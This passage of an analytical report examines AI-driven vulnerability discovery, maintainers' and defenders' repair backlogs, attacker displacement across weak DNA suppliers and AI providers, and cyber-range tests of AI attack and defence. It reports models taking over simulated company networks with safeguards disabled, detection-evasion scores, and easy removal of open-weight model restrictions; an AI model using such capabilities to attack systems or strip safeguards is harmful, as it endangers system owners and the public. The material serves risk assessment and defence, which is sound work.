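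Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how this worked for curl, a widely used data transfer program that he maintains. The project had asked to take part. On 5 November it received an email listing 23 ordinary bugs and 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic's analysis rated as low severity. The reports included ways to reproduce the problems and often a suggested patch. If each claimed vulnerability took two hours to check, one person would still need more than two working weeks to check all 45.

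By 9 November, according to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet judged the other nine. Only 24% of the 25 judged reports were vulnerabilities, compared with the dashboard's 94%.

The curl result doesn't disprove Anthropic's 94%, because the two rates measure different things. The 94% covers findings that outside firms have reviewed, and includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Developers have also tested curl unusually thoroughly, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. The curl result is still a better guide to a maintainer's workload, since curl's team had to examine 25 reports to find six vulnerabilities.

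Duplicate reports add to maintainers' load. Anthropic lowered several totals on its dashboard in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Maintainers may have spent time on those duplicates before the correction.

Stenberg thinks that refusing Anthropic's scans would not have spared curl all of this work, because other people with AI tools would probably have found and reported the same problems. The project has changed its rules to cope. In January it stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Since 26 October it has required people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so the team handles only serious ones in private. This saves staff time, but attackers can read about the lesser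 flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

### The volume of published flaws in 2026

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the total load. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck's count for the year had reached 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

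In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an association of security specialists, had forecast far fewer, with a central estimate of about 59,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The actual number was within the forecast's range, which extended to almost 118,000, but an organisation that hired for the central estimate would have planned for about 40% too few. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some of the rise comes from catalogues adding old records, so not every new entry is a newly discovered flaw.

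Software companies are also releasing far more fixes at once. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and Clubic reports more than 1,000 in November. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) puts Microsoft's July figure at 642 and reports that Oracle's July release grew from 309 fixes to 1,449 in a year. Customers then have to install these fixes. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

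Many of these reports come from defenders' own tools. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update. Those flaws were already in the browser, and finding them gave Google a chance to fix them before anyone exploited them. The volume of reports therefore shows that defenders have limited capacity to make repairs, not that attackers are succeeding more often.

The evidence that attacks are increasing is more mixed. As of July, CISA's list of exploited flaws had not grown faster than usual, according to Business Standard. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of published flaws, but the number of published flaws has doubled, so defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to patch urgently. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its own catalogue of exploited flaws that year.

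Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in November that the surge in reports had peaked. If AI tools are working through a limited stock of old flaws, the number of reports should eventually fall, but the backlog would still take time to clear. If a team that can handle 10 reports a day receives 12 a day for 100 days, it ends up with 200 waiting. Even if it then receives only 8 a day, it needs another 100 days to catch up.

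### Outages and hurried patching

Organisations can clear a backlog faster by testing less, but they risk breaking their own systems. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to halt departing flights across the country for about four hours.

Officials have directly linked only the NSA's outage to urgent patching. AI had recently helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said systems failed to restart after the patching that followed. The NSA itself said the failure happened during scheduled maintenance.

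The other outages were attributed to different causes, or were explained too vaguely to classify. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* adds that heavy traffic and reduced server capacity contributed. The FAA's failure involved ageing, overloaded equipment. Senator Mark Warner thought hurried security work had probably caused the disruptions. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former national security official, suspected the same of the NSA's failure. Their view is plausible for some outages, but the published explanations don't support it for all of them.

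Failed patches also return to the queue. Suppose nine new fixes a day reach a team that can install ten. If every installation succeeds, each fix takes an average of one day. If one installation in ten fails and the team has to repeat it, the nine fixes create ten jobs a day, which is the team's whole capacity, and delays grow without limit. Working faster may not help. If a team cuts tests to go from ten installations a day to 12, and its failure rate rises from 2% to 25%, its successful installations fall from 9.8 a day to nine.

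### Reports of child abuse

Police can also receive more reports than they can handle. Online platforms in the United States report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to investigators. The centre counted about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

The 2024 figure was only about 0.3% of the 20.5 million reports the centre received that year. But an AI-related report can take longer to assess, because investigators may have to work out whether an image shows a real child who needs help. A small increase also matters more when investigators are close to their limit. In the earlier table, a rise from 9 to 9.5 cases a day doubles the average time to complete a case, including for reports about a child in immediate danger.

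Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images could overwhelm police. This could happen even if such images remain a minority of reports. To estimate the effect, an assessor needs to know how many reports arrive, how long each kind takes to process, and how many reports investigators can handle.

### Can AI enlarge defenders' capacity?

AI can also help defenders clear their backlog of flaws. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used its publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. Mozilla, which has paid engineers and controls its own releases, found and fixed 271 flaws in one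 version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Even curl has benefited from AI tools. Before its first Mythos scan, three other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 merged fixes in eight to ten months, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). But Stenberg found that the patches AI tools suggest are often incomplete, so developers have to check and adjust them.

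These results show that AI-assisted repair can work on a large scale, but not whether repair is keeping up with discovery, because they don't include the number of flaws still unrepaired, the staff hours spent or the share of patches that later failed. The figures for company repairs and Firefox come from organisations with the authority and staff to act quickly, so an assessor shouldn't assume the same speed for a volunteer project.

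AI could also sort reports so that staff see the urgent ones first. If a team can recognise two urgent cases among 12 arrivals and always interrupts other work for them, those two take an average of three hours each, however long the others wait. CISA took a similar approach in June when it dropped fixed patching deadlines, according to Clubic. Organisations now have to start with flaws that attackers are using and with machines exposed to the internet.

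Sorting reports by severity works only if the ratings separate urgent cases from the rest. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If about nine in ten reports are given priority, the priority queue is nearly as long as the full one.

How much AI raises capacity also depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a fix takes one hour to verify, two to write and two to test and release. If AI does all of the writing, staff time falls from five hours to three, and a team that could handle ten cases a day can now handle about 17, enough for 12 arrivals a day. But if AI-assisted discovery also doubles arrivals from 9.5 to 19 a day, a team that had been keeping up falls behind, even though each repair takes less staff time.

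## Do attackers move to the least protected target or provider?

AI tools help well-staffed companies repair software faster, but an attacker can respond by choosing a victim that is slower to repair its software. This is an example of displacement, in which a defence leads an attacker to switch to another target, method or supplier. An assessor who counts every attack a defence turns away as prevented overstates the protection, because the attacker may strike elsewhere. Many attackers do give up, however, so assuming that they all find another way understates it.

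### Why average protection misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of DNA suppliers screen and stop every dangerous order, while the other 10% stop none. An attacker who approaches one supplier at random succeeds 10% of the time. If he makes ten independent approaches, his chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If he already knows which suppliers don't screen, he succeeds on the first approach.

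Average protection would also be 90% if every supplier stopped nine in ten dangerous orders. Knowing the industry well wouldn't help the attacker then, because his first order would have a 10% chance of getting through wherever he sent it. Uneven protection is therefore much weaker against informed attackers than even protection with the same average.

Let *k* be the share of attackers who know where the gaps are, and suppose the rest make one random approach. The share who succeed is then

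*k* + (1 − *k*) × 10%

If 30% of attackers know which providers don't screen, screening stops 63% of attempts instead of 90%. This lowers the capability threshold in the worked example at the start from 5% to about 1.4%.

Suppliers can make repeated attempts riskier by sharing alerts about refused orders. Since suppliers that screen would refuse this attacker anyway, an alert helps only if a supplier that doesn't screen acts on it or if it leads the police to him. The table shows how his chance of success within ten approaches to random suppliers depends on how often a refusal ends his attempts in one of these ways.

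| Chance that a refusal ends the attempt | Chance of success within ten approaches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Alerts do nothing against the attacker who knows where the gaps are, because nobody refuses him and so nobody sends an alert.

### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Economists distinguish three ways in which separate people's efforts can combine into shared protection:

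- **Weakest link:** protection depends on whoever does least. DNA suppliers are in this position when attackers know which of them is the most careless.
- **Total effort:** protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when volunteers each check part of a shared software library.
- **Best shot:** protection depends on whoever does most. If one laboratory develops a vaccine, it doesn't matter that the others failed.

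When an attacker can choose among several defenders, his chance of success depends on the weakest one. Assessors who average the defenders' strength are treating this weakest-link problem as one of total effort. Suppose three suppliers stop 98%, 95% and 60% of dangerous orders. An attacker who knows these rates chooses the third supplier and succeeds 40% of the time. Raising the worst supplier's rate to 80% would halve his chance of success, while raising the best supplier's to 100% would not affect it.

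The three cases also differ in how much they tempt people to rely on others. In a best-shot problem, most people have little reason to contribute if they expect someone else to succeed. In a weakest-link problem, anyone who does less than the others lowers everyone's protection, including their own. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants making their decisions in sequence. As the theory predicts, people relied on others least in weakest-link problems and most in best-shot ones.

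That result is only partly encouraging for DNA screening. A participant who sees what others have contributed knows that holding back will do damage, but a supplier rarely knows how well its competitors screen. Suppliers also differ in how much they gain from security. The one that gains least may choose a low standard, and the others cannot make up for it by improving their own checks. They can help more by paying for its screening or pressing for a law that requires screening.

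### When one party's neglect discourages the rest

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines why a careful company may stop investing in security if others are careless. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its own passengers' checked bags. The airline also carries bags transferred from other airlines, which it doesn't screen again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline.

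In their two-airline example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of accepting a bag with a bomb from one of its own passengers. If it doesn't suffer the explosion itself, a dangerous bag from the other airline can still reach it, with a 20% chance when that airline doesn't screen. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. Each airline's expected costs are:

| This airline | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
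|---|---|---|
| Screens | 95 | 295 |
| Doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves this one 100 and costs 95, so it is worthwhile. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 80, because a bag transferred from the other airline may destroy the aircraft anyway. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to, although each airline's costs are nearly three times as high when neither does.

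With more airlines, screening by a few can lead the rest to screen. Suppose three airlines face the same risks and screening costs each of them 85. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, screening is worth 81 to an airline if neither of the others screens, 90 if one does and 100 if both do, so none of them would start alone. But if a regulator made one airline screen, a second would gain by screening too, and then so would the third. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that insurance and legal liability won't necessarily get all the airlines to screen, and that it may take regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association.

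Kunreuther and Heal apply similar reasoning to computer networks, where an intruder who has reached one machine can more easily reach the rest. In the version published the following year, they add that the incentive to invest can in some situations approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. A threat model that assumes each organisation will protect itself in proportion to its own losses may therefore overestimate the security of a connected network.

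Burglary differs from the airline baggage case because a neighbour's visible alarm may send a burglar to the house without one, which gives that owner more reason to buy an alarm. Ransomware resembles burglary when criminals choose between unconnected firms. When they enter one firm through another, it resembles airline baggage. DNA screening is closer to the baggage case, since an epidemic that starts with an order filled by a careless supplier can also harm the customers and staff of a careful one.

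### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known evidence of displacement in terrorism comes from metal detectors, which American and other airports installed from January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows, using a database of international incidents, that aircraft hijackings fell steeply over the next three years while other hostage-taking rose. The other hostage-taking included kidnappings, sieges and hijackings of buses, trains and boats, which, like aircraft hijackings, can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity.

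*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how six policies affected different kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents but increased kidnappings, sieges and assassinations. They also found that fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler add that attacks on American diplomats became more common away from embassy grounds.

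The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article about Enders's work, reports that after 1973 other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one, so the detectors did not change the total number of terrorist incidents. They may even have increased the number of victims, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler.

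Later evidence is less clear. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used a different database to follow groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They found a complex mixture of displacement and spillover benefits, meaning reductions in attacks that the defence was not aimed at. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism, accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but describes displacement only as a possibility. It also notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. The evidence supports allowing for substantial displacement by organised terrorists, but not assuming that every blocked attack reappears elsewhere.

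The effect of metal detectors on hijackings also weakened over time. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new series of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers had found ways around the detectors. A short evaluation in the mid-1970s would have measured the initial drop but missed the later hijackings.

Displacement is mainly a problem for defences that protect particular targets. Arresting members of a group or cutting off its money leaves fewer people and resources for attacks anywhere. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that these offensive measures also benefit threatened countries that don't contribute, so each country may leave the work to the rest, and that a heavy-handed operation can provoke retaliation. Attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months after the American raid on Libya in 1986, then took about a year to return to their previous level.

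### How often does ordinary crime move?

Researchers have studied displacement much more often in ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as better locks and lighting. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests and signs that benefits spread beyond the measure's target in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime from the measure.

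The 26% is a share of tests, so it does not mean that 26% of prevented crimes moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers checked 574 separate inspections for evidence "consistent with" displacement or spillover, and it recommends using the figures only as a general guide. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of measures in larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

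Moving to a new target takes effort, and the offender may know little about the risks there. In interviews published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing a crime. A new measure can also deter crime at targets it doesn't cover, because offenders overestimate its reach. Hidden protection has a similar effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, which appeared to benefit society far more than the owners who paid for it. Thieves can't avoid the cars that have LoJack because they can't tell which ones do. The same reasoning supports Sentinel Bio's aim of keeping attackers unsure which DNA suppliers would let an order through.

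These findings probably understate displacement in AI misuse. Evaluators of crime prevention mostly checked nearby areas for short periods. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street, but someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. A person who has spent months planning a mass killing is also less likely to give up than an opportunistic thief. The crime studies are a better guide to casual misuse.

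An assessor can allow for displacement with two numbers. Let *s* be the share of blocked attacks that reappear elsewhere, and *h* the average harm of a displaced attack as a multiple of the harm the blocked attack would have caused. Then

net harm avoided = harm blocked × (1 − *s* × *h*)

The benefit of a defence depends on both the share of blocked attacks that move to another target or provider and how much harm they do there. If half of them move and do the same harm, the defence keeps half of its apparent benefit. If all of them move and each does 20% more harm, total harm rises by 20% of what the attacks would have done if they had not been blocked.

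### Small firms and countries without screening duties

Ransomware groups can choose between many small, weakly defended firms and a few large ones that may pay more. Suppose an attempt on a large firm has a 5% chance of earning $1 million, while one on a small firm has a 50% chance of earning $50,000. An attempt then earns $50,000 on average against the large firm and $25,000 against the small one, so a group that cares only about money attacks large firms. If better defences at large firms cut the chance of success there to 2%, the average falls to $20,000 and the group switches to small firms.

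A model that kept the group's choice of target fixed would predict a 60% fall in the group's income. If the group switches targets, its income falls by 50%, but its successful attacks rise from five to 50 per hundred attempts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much an attack harms a small firm beyond the ransom.

The SaferAI ransomware models show a somewhat similar pattern for a different reason. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI increases the number of attackers and successful attacks mainly against small firms. The number of groups attacking large firms barely changes, and their successes rise modestly. The modellers looked for "target uplift", in which AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims, and found no clear sign of it in ransomware.

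For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, especially with an AI that solved every test, but the number of successful attacks rose less. The modellers call all of these results illustrative. They also estimated attacks on small and large targets in separate scenarios, so a rise in attacks on small firms is not evidence that criminals left large ones. The rise does suggest that a developer who considers only well-defended companies could miss much of the harm.

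Countries that don't require DNA suppliers to screen orders give attackers a similar choice. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite research that links stronger security in one country to terrorist attacks in less protected ones. If attackers bomb another country instead, the protected country avoids the explosion. But if they buy DNA abroad to make a pathogen that spreads from person to person, the attack can still reach the country whose own suppliers refused the order.

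A national screening law can still stop some attackers, even if others order from abroad. Finding and using an unfamiliar foreign supplier takes time, and the order may have to pass a customs check or involve another person who could become suspicious. Suppose a law stops 80% of domestic orders, and 40% of the attackers it stops then obtain the material abroad. The law would stop 48% of attempts. If the country also persuaded foreign suppliers to stop half of the displaced orders that would otherwise succeed, the figure would rise to 64%. Stopping every domestic order instead would raise it only to 60%, because 40% of the additional attackers stopped would also obtain the material abroad.

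### Does one developer's caution achieve anything?

Developers who relax their safeguards, or oppose rules that would strengthen them, can argue that misusers will switch to another model. Rescorla gives this argument considerable support. He considers safeguards on hosted models only modestly effective and notes that unrestricted versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available. Removing the restrictions is fairly easy and reduces the model's ability only slightly, so even a well-funded attacker without AI expertise could benefit.

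The argument is correct if another provider offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and attackers know about it and can switch without expense or effort. But Rescorla also writes that attackers who have to use open-weight models must supply their own computing power and will get results slightly behind those of the best models. The remaining questions are how much worse the alternative is and how many attackers use it.

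In the worked example, AI raises technical success from 2% to 10%, and an outside barrier stops 90% of capable attempts, so two attacks a year succeed. Suppose the developer of that AI system blocks all misuse of it. The result depends on what else is available:

| Alternative model | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Weaker (7% technical success), and a quarter of attackers don't switch | 1.15 |
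| Weaker (7% technical success), and all attackers switch | 1.4 |
| Equally capable, and all attackers switch | 2 |

The last row is the only one where the developer's caution prevents no attacks. In the middle rows it prevents 0.6 to 0.85 attacks a year, which is a real benefit but not enough to bring the risk below the tolerance of one a year.

Delaying attackers is useful in itself. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards appears six months later, attackers stay at 2% until then, and the expected number of attacks in that half-year is 0.2 instead of one. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and the delay is more useful if defenders take advantage of it.

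As with CAPTCHAs, the extra cost of computing power may end a mass fraud campaign with thin margins, but it will hardly deter someone planning a single attack who needs a few weeks of advice. Switching to a model on their own computer can also make that person harder to find, since no provider logs their questions.

A developer's caution matters most for new abilities. When only one developer's model can do something dangerous, that developer's safeguards largely determine who can misuse the ability. As competitors catch up, protection comes to depend on the weakest safeguards among the models good enough for the task. Safeguards on a mediocre model may add almost no protection if stronger models are freely available.

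The benefit of caution is also hard to divide among developers. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and two attacks a year succeed if any of the five has weak safeguards, compared with 0.4 if none does. When all five have weak safeguards, each can truthfully claim that improving only its own would prevent no attacks, even though improving all five would prevent 1.6 a year. An assessor who evaluates each company separately would therefore give none of them credit for improving. As with the airlines, agreements or regulation could solve this problem.

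Open-weight releases limit that solution. A developer can't recall released weights, whereas a company that hosts its own model can tighten its safeguards later, just as an airline that has neglected screening can start. Rescorla also warns that better methods of removing restrictions may later unlock models that once seemed safe. If one of the five developers releases its weights, later caution by all five can't bring the number of attacks back to 0.4 while the released model remains good enough for the task and the outside barriers stay the same.

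## How can tests measure help to defenders as well as attackers?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, defenders can use the model as freely as attackers can. To judge whether a release leads to more successful attacks, an assessor has to measure how much the model helps each side. Most published tests measure only how much a model helps attackers, usually against systems that nobody is defending.

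### Attack tests with nobody defending

AISI measures attack skill in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

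Models improved quickly on this range. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* let each model use up to ten million tokens, the fragments of text models read and write. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The later version also finished an industrial range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, and that is better evidence of improvement.

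AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if it already had network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A noisy attack therefore scored as well as a quiet one, although a security team would be much more likely to stop the noisy one.

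AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and people or programs that respond during an attack. In July, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms.

### A hardened range, still without a security team

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that includes part of what it had planned. The simulated company has separate networks for its offices, system management and research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. AISI had expected the range to defeat every model released in 2026,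 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least about 78%, at 95% confidence.

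The range was easier to attack than a well-defended network. Nobody monitored it or responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

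The length of the attacks suggests how much a security team could help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. A team that noticed the intrusion and isolated the affected machines within five hours would have interrupted all 12 runs, while one that needed a day would have been too late for at least half of them. AISI could measure this directly by adding a team to the range and recording when it first notices the attack.

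### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

In September, the security company Irregular and OpenAI jointly tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of tests. FrontierCyber uses current commercial products with no planted flaws, CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios, and a set of narrower challenges tests separate skills.

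| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved out of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Narrow challenges: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The model became much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, a difference testers couldn't have seen on a range without alarms. This is modest evidence that detection remained a useful barrier, although 52% is an average over isolated exercises, not the chance of evading a real security team.

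Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later the same model took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two findings are compatible, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and AISI's configuration error helped the model. But a developer that cited Irregular's conclusion as a general limit on Astra would now be overestimating how well hardening protects against it.

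### Tests of finding and fixing flaws

Some tests measure defensive skill directly. In BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software, AI agents must detect, exploit or patch a flaw, so testers can compare a model's attack and repair skills on similar material. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Both sets of original results predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

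A patch can also stop an attack by breaking the program. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, criticise existing patching tests for including too few checks that the repaired software still handles ordinary use. They also point out that the tests cover only parts of attack and defence, so high scores on several of them don't measure a whole defence.

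Trials on working systems avoid some of these problems. Over a month in 2026, teams from nine UK government organisations used AI models to scan their public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The centre warns that finding weaknesses isn't the same as fixing them. Departments fixed all the critical ones, but other defences already covered some of the findings, so the count overstates the protection gained. The £32 also excludes the time staff spent checking the results.

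A more recent government figure includes repairs. Two pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This comes closer to measuring protection, but the number of attacks prevented depends on how many of those flaws an attacker would have found and used.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested several models on a copy of AISI's own cloud research platform. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a route that combined five steps, and the tokens cost less than £150. Having a model review the source code took the least effort to set up but the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort serious findings from many exaggerated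 ones.

The copy had the same monitoring as the live platform, so the exercise also tested detection. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognised some of it as abnormal. AISI then fixed the problems. Repeating the same attacks afterwards would show how much harder the fixes had made them, which a list of findings cannot show.

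### Tests of noticing and responding

Threat hunting means searching a system's records for signs of an intruder. In April 2026 the security company Simbian published a test of this skill based on records of realistic attacks. Williams (2026) reports in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* that the best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. It found three times as much evidence as Gemini 3 Flash, but cost about 100 times as much.

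Simbian sells a security product that it claims is 95% accurate in customers' systems, so it benefits if general models look inadequate on their own. The 95% and the 46% come from different settings, and the models in the test had only a simple program to guide them. The scores are also for the models available in April and don't include Astra.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an AI attacker and AI defenders on the same simulated network. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to capture hidden files called flags. The table shows how many it captured when the same model also controlled the defence.

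| Defence | Flags captured on a 6-machine network | Flags captured on a 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defending agent on one machine achieved little on the larger network because the attacker could use similar machines nearby. The network-wide defences stopped the attacker completely, but on the larger network they did so partly by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut out a company's customers. The defenders had administrators' passwords and full knowledge of the network, which many organisations would hesitate to give an AI agent.

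Results varied more on more realistic networks, where the defender also had 30 minutes to prepare. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but made errors in its response, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. A test that scored only detection speed would have wrongly ranked the smaller model higher.

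Most of the researchers work for a security company or for the company that provided the more realistic networks, so both companies have a commercial interest in such tests. An independent team could repeat the experiment and also measure how much ordinary work the network still supports. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) partly does this by including simulated users and comparing AI defenders with people, but only five people took part, which is too few for a precise comparison.

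### Why one gain can't be subtracted from the other

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of 32 steps in AISI's April tests, found 46% of the evidence in Simbian's tests, and blocked every attack on two small networks. These scores are in different units, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how the number of attacks would change. Three problems would remain even if the scores were comparable.

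A model can help some defenders without helping others. If a bank uses a model to repair its software but a clinic has no staff to do the same, the bank's repairs don't protect the clinic's patients.

Defenders also benefit later than attackers, because they usually need approval before they can use a new tool. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers. He recommends starting with low-risk tasks, in which the agent often advises a person instead of changing a system directly.

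Finally, a defender who finds a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it and system owners install the fix. The repair backlogs at open-source projects show how long this can take. An attacker who finds a flaw can do harm as soon as he has a working exploit.

### Comparing four conditions

A better measure is the number of successful attacks under each of four conditions: neither side has the model, only attackers have it, only defenders have it, or both do. In the worked example at the start, AI raises attackers' technical success from 2% to 10% of 200 attempts a year. Suppose the same model also lets defenders stop 98% of capable attempts instead of 90%.

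| Who has the model | Capable attempts a year | Share stopped | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 | 90% | 0.4 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Defenders only | 4 | 98% | 0.08 |
| Both sides | 20 | 98% | 0.4 |

The attackers' gain alone adds 1.6 successful attacks a year, and the defenders' gain alone removes 0.32. Subtracting one from the other predicts a net rise of 1.28. But when both sides have the model, the number of successful attacks doesn't rise, because the better defence now applies to 20 capable attempts instead of four and so stops more of them.

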